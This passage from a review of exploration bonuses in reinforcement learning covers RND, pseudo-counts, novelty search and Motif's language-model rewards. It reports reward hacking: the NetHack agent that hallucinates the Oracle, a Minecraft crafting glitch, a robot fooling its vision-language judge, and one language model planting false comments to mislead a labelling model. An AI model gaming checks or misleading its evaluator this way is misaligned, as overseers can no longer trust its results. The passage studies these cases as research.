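For example, if the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, which is what counting would give for a screen that had appeared twice in a hundred. Unlike a count, N̂ can be above zero for a screen that the agent has never seen, provided the screen resembles earlier ones. The bonus is

0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1.

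The researchers tested the idea in Freeway by having the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk upward for 250,000, and repeat the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. It remained a fraction of the true count, which was 1,285 by the end, so it is more useful for ranking states by familiarity than for counting visits.

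When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to A3C, a policy-gradient agent, the agent failed to learn in 10 of 60 games, down from 15. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of DQN with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

### Predicting a random network

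Density models are hard to use with the many parallel copies of a game that large training runs need. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a simpler bonus, usually known as RND:

bonus = ‖ f̂(x;θ) − f(x) ‖²

Here *x* is the screen and *f* is a neural network with random weights that never change. The second network, *f̂*, has weights θ and trains to reproduce the output of *f* on the screens that the agent visits. Although that output has no meaning of its own, the error of *f̂* indicates how unfamiliar a screen is, because *f̂* becomes accurate on screens like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others. The researchers checked this by training *f̂* on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error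 on new ones.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the method some theoretical support. It shows that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected error equals the variance among the predictions of many separately trained networks, a common measure of uncertainty. For real networks, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error is not a visit count and falls at a rate that depends on the details of training. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method also needs a suitable initialisation of the random network, and the bonus disappears over time as *f̂* learns to generalise.

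RND adds its novelty bonus to the score, but Burda and colleagues stop the score return when a game ends and let the novelty return continue into the next game. Suppose an agent could try a difficult jump towards a secret room but would probably die. If all future reward stopped at death, the agent might never risk the jump, even though it could start again and go on exploring. The score return has to stop at death because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this for ever. The agent therefore learns separate estimates of future score and future novelty, and adds them together.

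### A bonus in Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a moving skull, fetch a key and carry it back to a door. An agent that moves at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Even with perfect play, some rewards are hundreds of steps apart.

With RND, every screen earns a large bonus at first. The predictor soon learns the area where each game begins, and the bonus there falls. Screens further away still earn more, so the agent learns to reach them, until they become familiar too. Taking the key changes part of the picture and going through a door replaces all of it, so the bonus can keep the agent exploring while the score stays the same.

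Burda and colleagues plot the bonus over one game in which the agent passed through 17 rooms, opened two doors, and collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet. The bonus rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle, or lost a life. The largest spike came at the end, when the agent picked up a torch for the first time.

Agents that received only the bonus, and no reward for points, still found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They scored points along the way because they needed keys to reach new rooms, but their scores did not stay high, since collecting the same objects again earned little bonus.

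The next table shows the final average scores with both rewards. PPO is the standard policy-gradient algorithm that trained all three agents. The "next-screen bonus" rewards errors in predicting random features of the next screen from the current screen and action.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND | PPO with next-screen bonus | Average human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
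| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three of the six games. In a longer experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once.

Finishing the level is hard because the last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but then disappears. The player must therefore leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points at once. The bonus does not reward saving keys enough to make up for those points, so the agent found the right plan only rarely and by accident.

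Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, the bonus often led it to jump back and forth over a skull, move in between laser gates, or step on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so stay unfamiliar.

### The same agent with different bonuses

RND's average of 8,152 is more than twice the 3,700 that Burda and colleagues list for the pseudo-count agent, but the two agents differ in much more than the bonus. The pseudo-count agent used DQN and trained for about 100 million frames, while the RND agent used PPO, 128 parallel copies of the game and nearly two billion frames.

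Taiga, Fedus and colleagues, in *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), removed this difference by adding several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time. The tests covered Montezuma's Revenge, a set of seven games with sparse rewards that includes the six in the table, and the whole Atari suite.

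The bonuses raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge but did not meaningfully outperform ε-greedy across the hard games. Methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy in games where points are easy to find. Extending training from 200 million frames to a billion did not improve the bonuses' results in the hard games. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), had found no significant improvement even in Montezuma's Revenge. Taiga and colleagues conclude that recent gains in that game may come more from changes in the agent's architecture than from better exploration, and that good results on a single game may have hidden how slow progress was.

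This shows that the benefit of the bonus depends on the agent that receives it. The results in the table still hold, because the agents with and without RND use the same learning algorithm. RND's own tests also suggest this dependence. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results in Montezuma's Revenge, and so did running more copies of the game in parallel. The losses in easier games are not surprising, because looking for new sights leaves an agent less time to score.

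### The noisy-television problem

The agent with the next-screen bonus did worse in Montezuma's Revenge than an agent with no bonus. It spent its time going back and forth between two rooms. In these experiments, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether one more step will take it across. The prediction error there never goes away, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus.

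Some novelty bonuses reward an agent for failing to predict what it will see next. They are meant to encourage the agent to explore what it has not yet learned, but they also reward it for watching things that are impossible to predict. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent watches a television showing static forever because no amount of experience makes the next picture predictable.

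One solution is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error, since predictions of static can't improve. Burda and colleagues note that this tends to take a lot of computation. RND avoids part of the problem because its predictor only has to match the output of a fixed network for a screen it already has, rather than predict the next screen. At the edge of a room there are two possible outcomes, and both soon become familiar. A television that never shows the same picture twice is harder to handle, and Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that RND can keep assigning high novelty to random observations.

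An agent trained to play *Pokémon Red* ran into the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for novelty keeps watching a source of unpredictable images. In this game, the player walks through a large world, catches and trains creatures, and wins badges by defeating gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns its first badge. To encourage exploration, the agent's developer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching new screens. The program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared each screen with its closest matches in the collection. If none was within a set distance, the agent received a reward and the program stored the screen.

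In Whidden's account, which Dharna and colleagues publish, this seemed to work at first. The agent quickly left the starting room and got outside. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in a part of the first town that had animated water, flowers, and characters walking around. Together, these kept producing screens with no close match in the collection, so watching them earned rewards more easily than walking to the next town. Whidden discovered this by looking at where the agent was stuck, and then raised the distance at which a screen counted as new. The animations stopped earning rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

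The fix worked because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. Suppose moving flowers and water put a screen at a distance of 4 from its closest match, and a new street puts it at 50. Both earn a reward with a threshold of 2, but only the street does with a threshold of 10. If the town also had a large television whose static changed the screen by 60, any threshold high enough to exclude the static would also exclude the street.

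A higher threshold can also prevent the agent from being rewarded for progress that changes only a few pixels. In Montezuma's Revenge, holding a key barely changes the screen but determines which rooms the player can enter. If taking the key changed the screen by only 3, the agent would get no reward under the threshold of 10. Whidden could accept this limitation because the bonus was meant to help the agent navigate.

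Another remedy would be to give the agent a description of the scene instead of raw pixels, so that a flower has the same description in every frame. Dharna and colleagues expect that this could just move the problem to a higher level, where the agent would look for new ways to produce unfamiliar descriptions. They also expect such traps to be harder to diagnose in more complex tasks than in this one, where the cause was visible on the screen.

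### Novelty inside a search

*Classical Planning with Simulators* (Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, 2015) uses novelty to decide which states a search should keep, without adding it to the reward. Its algorithm, IW(1), searches the game breadth-first, trying shorter sequences of actions before longer ones. It keeps a new state only if at least one of the console's 128 bytes of memory has a value that it has not had before in the current search. It discards every other state, along with everything that might have followed from it. When the search ends, the agent takes the first action on the path with the highest discounted score.

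This rule makes the search small enough to go deep. Each of the 128 bytes can have 256 values, and each state has at most 18 successors, so the search generates at most

128 × 256 × 18 = 589,824 states

however deep it goes. With a limit of 150,000 simulated frames per decision, IW(1) and a related method that discards nothing normally looked between 6 and 22 seconds ahead, compared with about a third of a second for ordinary breadth-first search.

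IW(1) scored higher than UCT in 31 of 54 games and lower in 19. Freeway shows why, since UCT's samples almost never include the 240 or more upward moves needed to cross. In IW(1), each new height should give some byte a new value, so the search keeps the states that lead across. IW(1) chose an action every five frames and UCT every frame. But when the researchers also limited UCT to one choice every five frames, it did not improve in Freeway, and its performance fell by up to half in some games where it had done well.

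Novelty in this sense cannot outweigh a point, but it can make the search discard states that lead to one. Suppose the search has already reached a door without the key and has also picked up the key somewhere else. Carrying the key to the door is a new combination, but each part has occurred before, so IW(1) discards the states on the way back to the door unless some other byte takes a new value. A variant, IW(2), keeps a state if any *pair* of byte values is new, but it could generate up to 19 billion states. In Montezuma's Revenge, IW(1), UCT and breadth-first search all scored zero. Only the related method, which alternates between the most novel state and the one with the highest score, earned any points.

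Later versions treat a value as new again if the search reaches it with a higher score than before. This would help in the example with the key, because picking up the key earns points. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) reports that one such version, which also breaks ties in favour of higher scores, outperformed UCT in 44 of 53 games. Another version uses features of the screen instead of the console's memory. With half a second per decision, it was the best player in 31% of games, compared with 33% for a human expert. With 32 seconds, it beat human experts in about 76% of games. O'Toole and colleagues' planner, which adds learned networks, belongs to the same family.

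In UCT, a designer could add a count-based or RND bonus to the reward R, but the agent might then give up points to see something new. Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search and the modified search by Moerland and colleagues avoid this by keeping their measures of what is unexplored out of R.

### Exploring first and training afterwards

By the time an agent trained on a novelty bonus has learned to reach an unfamiliar room, the room is more familiar and the largest bonuses are elsewhere. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that exploring this way is wasteful. If a program can save and restore the game, it can return to the edge of the known area without training a policy to get there. They therefore search for a good course of play first, then train a policy to reproduce it.

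The Go-With-Uncertainty search restarts dead copies of the game from the surviving copy with the highest score, using RND's error to break ties. For Atari games, it runs four groups of 32 copies. In Montezuma's Revenge, each copy plays for 5 to 15 steps at a time. If every copy in a group dies, the group goes back a few saved states and tries again, which helps when the player has already jumped into a fatal fall. After 10 to 20 rounds, all the copies in a group move to the group's best state.

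An artificial example shows how this cloning can help. At every step along the right path, one branch continues it and one leads into a trap. Inside the traps, four out of every six branches are dead ends. A copy that picks branches at random has a 1 in 2ᴰ chance of staying on the right path for *D* steps. But copies in the traps keep dying, and clones of the survivors replace them. The expected share of copies on the right path falls from 1 to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and never drops below 1/4. With enough copies, the search needs a number of steps roughly proportional to *D* log *D*, compared with 2ᴰ for an exhaustive search. The example suits the method because all the dead ends are in the traps. If the right path were more dangerous than the alternatives, cloning the survivors would draw copies away from it.

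The search produces a list of saved states but no policy, so in the second stage PPO trains an agent to play from a state near the end of that list. As the agent succeeds, training starts from earlier and earlier states, until the agent can play from the beginning. The emulator sometimes repeats the previous action, so memorising a sequence of moves is not enough.

| Game | RND | Go-Explore | Search alone | Policy after training |
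|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 6,945 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The search results are averages over 100 runs of at most 600 million frames each, and the policies come from ten training runs per game. Outside Atari, with images as its only input, the method also produced policies that used a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail, open a door and move a ball to a target, with success rates of at least 95%. An extra point for first touching the right object helped the search in those tasks.

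The saving applies only to exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge the search used 400 million frames, about a fifth of what RND's agent used in total, but training a policy on an Atari game took another 15 to 20 billion. The search could also restore saved states, which RND's agent could not. This ability cannot explain the search's whole lead, because Go-Explore has it too, but it does restrict the method to games and simulators that allow states to be restored.

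Because the search ranks copies by score before it considers novelty, it can get stuck repeating a loop that earns points. Mhammedi and Cohan found a bug that allows this in Montezuma's Revenge, in a room with a rope and a rolling skull. A player who carries a key and jumps from the rope onto the skull's platform loses the key but gains points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the player can repeat this indefinitely. Novelty only breaks ties, so it has no effect here because the looping copy always has the higher score. The researchers wrote a check that recognises the jump from the screen and treats it as a death.

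The researchers did not correct another loop, in which some of their highest-scoring policies keep the agent near the first room, waiting for its key to reappear, instead of sending it to distant rooms for other keys. They regard this as a legitimate feature of the game, since some levels require that key more than once. Waiting can also help the agent finish a level faster, so the agent can score higher by seeing less of the game.

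## Bonuses learned from a language model's judgments

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for any unfamiliar sight, whether or not it is useful. This is a serious problem in NetHack, where every game has a new dungeon and most unfamiliar sights are useless. Yet even a person who has never played would guess that opening a door is better than bumping into a wall. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) takes this kind of common sense from a language model and turns it into a reward.

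### From preferences to a reward

The language model's only role is to compare the short messages, such as "The door opens.", that NetHack prints on 10% to 20% of its screens. To collect messages, the researchers trained ordinary agents on the score in ten runs of a billion steps each, and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps of each run. They drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations and gave them to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

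Llama is prompted to describe what it knows about NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose the one more likely to mean progress, or neither. The prompt includes a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. In one pair, Llama chose a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet over "It's solid stone." The choice was sensible, although Llama's explanation mistook the staircase for a way down.

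Klissarov and colleagues estimate that 100,000 such comparisons take about 72 GPU hours. Llama is therefore far too slow to judge every step of a training run, so the second phase trains a small network to imitate its preferences. The network gives each message *m* a number r(m), and it predicts that Llama will prefer m₁ to m₂ with probability

P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = exp r(m₁) / ( exp r(m₁) + exp r(m₂) )

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P for the message that Llama chose. If Llama chose neither, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. Suppose the network assigns a reward of 2 to the first message and 0 to the second, so that P for the first is about 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if Llama chose the first message, 2.13 if it chose the second, and 1.13 if it chose neither. When Llama chooses neither, the loss is smallest if the rewards are equal, so training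 moves them closer together.

Before the agent sees these numbers, the researchers rescale them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward for a message is then

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least the median, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold removes some of the noise in Llama's judgments, but it also means that a bad event costs the agent nothing. Messages about kicking the pet kitten are near the bottom of the ranking, and they earn 0, the same as a dull message.

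Dividing by the cube of the count leaves little reward for repetition. A message that earns 1 the first time earns 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third, and the total would never exceed about 1.2, however often the message was repeated. When Klissarov and colleagues left the count out, the agent fell into loops. Llama's preferences encouraged the agent to try armour and weapons, which its available actions did not let it use.

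In the third phase, the agent learns to play by PPO, as the RND agents did, on the sum

r = α₁·r_int + α₂·r_game

For the score task both weights are 0.1. With α₂ = 0, the agent never receives the game's reward at all.

### Higher scores without training on the score

Averaged over ten training runs, agents that trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than agents that trained on the score itself, and agents that trained on both scored higher still. RND and two other novelty bonuses brought no significant improvement over the score alone.

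The optimal reward problem would lead one to expect the first result from a limited learner, though it sounds paradoxical. The score was also not entirely absent from the training, since the prompt mentions it and the messages came from agents that had trained on it. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the hint from the prompt, agents still did well, though the hint helped considerably. When they discarded all pairs with a message from a game that scored above 700, performance hardly changed. It collapsed only when they lowered the limit to 400, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs. Motif therefore seems to need enough variety for Llama to compare, but not examples of good play. Llama's judgments also matter, because an agent that received the same reward for every message was not competitive.

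The agent scored highest when α₂, the weight on the game score, was about equal to α₁, the weight on the bonus. As the researchers raised α₂ further, the agent's score fell to that of an agent trained on the score alone.

Motif also helped where the game's reward is rare. In two tasks, the agent earns a reward of 50 only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward, alone or with RND, never succeeded. Motif's agents made significant progress even without the task's reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents trained with RND learned more slowly than Motif's but performed better by the end of training.

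### Survival and anticipation

This is partly because going down a level and collecting the gold there both earn points, so an agent trained only on the score descends before it is strong enough for the monsters it meets. Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards learned to fight first and then used that skill to go deeper. They died sooner than agents trained on Motif's reward alone, but collected more gold and scored more points.

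A NetHack player starts with a cat or dog that helps in fights. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the player more. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, give or take 25 percentage points. Klissarov and colleagues count this as evidence that Motif captures human intuitions. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Motif's agents had less reason to kill the pet, since the learned reward has no penalty for it.

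A second explanation is that Motif's reward arrives early. The messages with the highest rewards include "The door opens.", "You find a hidden door." and one about moving a boulder. These events have little value in themselves, but each tends to come just before something valuable. A novelty bonus arrives only once the agent has entered the new room, so the agent must work out which of its earlier actions led there. Motif already rewards the agent when it finds or opens the door, which is why Klissarov and colleagues compare their reward to a value function. The penalty on a fatal move helped a three-step search in the same way.

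This account is plausible, but no experiment isolated the effect of anticipation. The ranking is also noisier than the best examples suggest. "It's a wall." is among the most highly rewarded messages, and Llama tended to favour longer messages regardless of what they described.

The preferences depend on the prompt, so one sentence in it can change the agent's goal. The next table compares three such sentences with a prompt that gives no hint.

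| Instruction to Llama | Change in behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Prefer agents that fight | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The third instruction worked a little too well. Llama took it to cover any target, and the resulting reward also favoured attacking the pet.

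### Dreaming of the Oracle

The hardest task in the study was to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 when it stands next to the Oracle and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without expert demonstrations. Agents trained on only the task's reward or only Motif's reward never found the Oracle, but agents trained on both completed the task about 30% of the time.

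When Klissarov and colleagues watched these agents play, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. The program that checks for success looks at the map on the screen, and declares the task complete if the Oracle's symbol is in a square next to the agent's. It does not check whether the Oracle is really there. The agent had learned to make the symbol appear:

1. It stays near the start and survives for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold turns up.
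2. It kills the yellow mold and eats the corpse, which is hallucinogenic. While the player hallucinates, NetHack draws each monster as some other, randomly chosen creature.
3. It waits for another monster to come close and, against its usual habit, does not attack.
4. Sooner or later the game draws that monster as the Oracle, and the task counts as complete.

Pierluca D'Oro, who led the work with Martin Klissarov, describes the case in a post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. "Wireheading" usually means that an agent tampers with the signal its reward depends on instead of doing what the signal should measure, and in this case the agent tampers with its own eyesight.

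A reader who knew the game doubted that this could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinating player would need to spend about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner would not survive that. One of the two lead authors rechecked the agent's play and replied in the comments that the agent had avoided this problem by pressing Enter, which makes the game draw a new hallucination without letting any game time pass. The monster cannot attack during this, so the agent can stand next to it and press Enter until the Oracle appears.

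The paper and D'Oro's post both give a success rate of 30%. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story in their 2026 collection, give 40% and do not mention the discrepancy. The 30% figure is safer because it comes from the people who ran the experiment.

The agent found the hallucination trick by trial and error, as it would have found any other source of reward. The trick did not come from Llama, which had judged pairs of messages before this agent existed.

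### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*. An agent behaves acceptably when it optimises either of two rewards alone, but misbehaves when it optimises their sum. According to D'Oro, Motif's reward taught the agent to survive, fight and eat, and these skills allowed it to exploit a flaw in the other reward.

The two agents behaved acceptably for very different reasons. The agent with Motif's reward played sensibly, while the agent with the task's reward did no harm only because it learned nothing, as D'Oro also points out. The task's reward already rewarded hallucinated Oracles, so it was hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense before anybody added a bonus. A perfect maximiser of the task's reward alone would have had no reason to prefer the real Oracle to a hallucinated one. In this respect the case resembles Pan and colleagues' experiments,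 in which a misspecified reward did more damage as agents became more capable.

The Oracle case shows that a bonus can give an agent the ability to exploit another reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping term is one more thing for a policy to exploit, but here the agent exploited the success reward rather than the added term. A designer who inspected Motif's reward on its own, or watched an agent trained on it alone, would have found nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the two rewards are combined, and their weights left little doubt that the success reward would dominate. Success earned a reward of 50 with a weight of 10, while the learned reward had a weight of 0.1.

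The researchers then closed the loophole by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often than before. So the skills used for the trick were also enough for the real task, and the agent had taken the easier of two routes to the same reward. Agents with only Motif's reward did slightly better than the baselines. Klissarov and colleagues expect that mentioning the Oracle in the prompt would help, since only one of the dungeon's two branches leads to it.

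### The same request in other words

The agent also stopped hallucinating after a change to the prompt that was not intended as a fix. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning to test how much the wording mattered. The new prompt uses the word "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asks Llama to summarize each message, comment on its own uncertainty, and choose the message that shows improvement towards the goal. On the original Oracle task, with the loophole still open, agents trained with this prompt went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle.

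On the score task, the two prompts gave about the same results, with or without the game's reward. This makes the finding more worrying, because a designer who compared the prompts by score would have judged them interchangeable. Nor could anyone have told from the prompts themselves which agent would hallucinate. The change in wording shifts some of Llama's preferences, which slightly changes the learned reward and therefore what the agent tries early in training. If one route to the Oracle starts to earn reward before the other, the agent will keep improving at that one. The experiment tested only one alternative wording, so it cannot show which of the changes mattered or how often a random rewording would lead to the trick.

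The results for a Minecraft agent also depended on what it could do at the outset. Dharna and colleagues recount that researchers at OpenAI first trained the agent to imitate people in online videos, then rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond. Because of a glitch in the game, if a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player has not crafted it and cannot use it. The reward counted such items, so the agent was rewarded for a crafting table that did not exist. Without a real one, it could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

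Another version of the agent, trained on only the first few minutes of human games, did not use this glitch. The researchers think it had stronger habits of gathering wood and crafting tools properly, since nearly all games begin that way. An agent that can use real tools does better without the glitch, because a phantom item earns one reward and blocks all later ones. The Oracle task ends with the first success, so an agent that exploits it loses no later rewards. Greater skill made the exploit possible in NetHack but would have made it pointless in Minecraft, so whether more skill makes an agent safer depends on whether the exploit would make it lose later rewards.

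### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a large collection of messages before its agent can start. For its sparse tasks, those messages came from agents trained on the score, a reward that a designer with a truly sparse task would not have. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for an advance collection with a system called ONI. As the agent plays, a language model on a separate machine labels messages from its games, and the reward changes while the agent is learning from it.

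The language model cannot keep up with the game. The agent takes around 30,000 steps per second, and over a run of two billion steps, which lasts 19 to 20 hours, the model labels about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% as many. ONI can use these labels in three ways:

- **Retrieval** stores each message with its label, "helpful" or "unhelpful", and gives no reward for a message that has no label yet.
- **Classification** trains a network to predict the label, so that it can also judge new messages.
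- **Ranking** compares pairs of messages, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, and did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Motif had used an extra billion steps of play to gather its messages. Retrieval did almost as well as classification, probably because the same few messages keep recurring early in the game. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. Ranking, the most elaborate of the three, did not improve results significantly.

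With Llama 2, Motif produced clearly better agents when it used the 70-billion-parameter model than when it used the 7-billion-parameter one. When Zheng, Henaff and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference in the agents' performance between the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models.

One of their baselines nearly matched Motif and ONI without ever calling a language model. It adds up standard word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, for the message and for a sentence that describes the goal. The reward is the similarity between the two sums, divided by the cube of the message count. Without the count, the method failed completely. The goal sentence mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs, and many useful messages contain those same words, so on these tasks matching words may be almost as good as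 judging events.

The word-vector method fails when the goal is more complicated. This method and ONI were each given two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The word vectors for the two goals are nearly the same, because they are made by adding up words and the sum doesn't show which action is negated. The agents trained on these vectors behaved almost identically, whereas ONI produced one agent that mostly fought and another that mostly collected gold.

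Zheng, Henaff and colleagues knew about the hallucination trick but kept the original Oracle task for completeness, so a success in their results can mean that the agent found either the real Oracle or a hallucinated one. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also includes an online version of the method, with prompts that still tell the language model to prefer agents that maximise the score. Neither kind of online learning would fix the Oracle task, because the flaw is in the game's reward rather than the learned one.

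### Separate rewards for separate skills

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate learned reward for each of five skills, rather than a single one to cover everything from fighting to shopping. One skill explores a level and survives there, one looks for stairs down, one looks for stairs up, one trades with shopkeepers, and one uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. The game's messages alone gave too little context for such specific preferences, so the researchers also gave the language model the character's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the last 100 steps.

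A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, writes short programs that decide when each skill may start and when it should stop. Given a new task in plain English, it writes another program that switches between the finished skills, then tests and corrects the code before the agent plays. On a set of early-game tasks, this agent did better without further training than existing methods trained on each task.

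MaestroMotif also separates the rewards that Motif combines. Motif adds its reward to the task's reward and trains one behaviour on the sum, which led to the Oracle agent's failure. MaestroMotif trains each skill on its own reward and uses a program to choose which skill to run, so no skill is rewarded for passing a task's success check. That should rule out this failure, although the system was not designed for that purpose and the benchmark does not test it. A skill could still exploit its own reward, and a faulty program could still choose the wrong skill.

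### Reward functions written as code

Language models can also write the reward function itself. Eureka, Text2Reward and Auto MC-Reward (for Minecraft) all work this way, as Zheng, Henaff and colleagues explain in their review of the field. The language model receives a description of the task and writes a program that computes a reward from the state of the game. An agent trains on this reward, and the language model then uses statistics on the agent's performance to revise the program.

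This loop is close to the optimal reward problem, but uses a language model instead of an exhaustive search or a gradient. It has the same weakness. If the statistics included the Oracle task's success rate, a program that encouraged eating yellow molds would look like an improvement.

A person can read such a program and see what it rewards, which is much harder with Motif's network. But the program needs access to the game's variables, through the source code or a detailed description, and it has to state its rules explicitly. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues doubt that this would work well for images or for free text such as NetHack's messages, where Motif and ONI need no such rules.

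### Rewards from images

Most games do not describe every event in text. One solution is to use a model trained on both pictures and text to reward the agent when the screen resembles a written description of the goal. *MineDojo* did this for Minecraft in 2022. *SENSEI* (2024) uses such general-purpose models to guide exploration towards behaviour that people would find meaningful, since other intrinsic rewards mostly lead agents to low-level interactions with objects.

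The clearest report of an agent exploiting such a model comes from robotics rather than games. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and a vision-language model judged from images whether it had succeeded. The policy trained only on these judgments. Its reward rose throughout training, but it never completed the task. The model often judged the task complete too early, and the agent learned to produce situations in which the model made this mistake.

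A more accurate language model would have helped the robot, because the simulator's check was right and the model was wrong. It would not have helped the NetHack agent, because the model's judgments in the Oracle case were reasonable and the game's own check was wrong.

A language model is especially easy to mislead when it reads text written by the system it is judging. Dharna and colleagues describe a program in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first began adding comments to its code claiming that trivial puzzles required difficult skills, and the second copied these claims into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code without its comments. Motif's agent has less opportunity to mislead its language model, because NetHack generates the messages and the agent can only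 trigger them through its actions.

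## Methods that keep a bonus from changing the goal

Most fixes for misleading bonuses have come after someone saw an agent go wrong. Whidden raised the novelty threshold after the *Pokémon Red* agent stopped to watch the water, and Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check for one specific jump. Since 2022, several research groups have looked for methods that prevent such problems in advance. These methods keep the bonus as a guide during learning but try to ensure that the agent ends up pursuing the score.

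### A bonus that makes looping pay

Suppose an agent stands on square A, next to an exit. Leaving earns 1 point and ends the game. The agent can also step into a side room, B, and come back, which takes two steps and earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should leave at once, because each trip to B cuts the value of the exit by 19%. The designer then adds a bonus of 0.3 for entering B, hoping that exploring will lead the agent to more points.

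| Trips to B before leaving | Score alone | Score plus bonus | Score plus corrected bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Two | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Never leaves | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, making one more trip is always better than leaving, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever. The corrected bonus comes from a potential of 1/3 for B and 0 everywhere else. Entering B still earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Going back subtracts 1/3, which is discounted to 0.3 at the start of the trip because it comes one step later. The two amounts cancel on every trip, so leaving at once is the best policy again.

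Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this kind of loop on learning agents. The agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid with a wall or a line of lava in the way. One bonus rewarded each step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize steps that increased it. Moving back and forth between two squares could therefore earn a discounted total of up to 2.0, about as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task. With the same distance used as a potential, 17 of 20 learned to reach the goal at least some of the time.

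### Paying the bonus back at the end of the game

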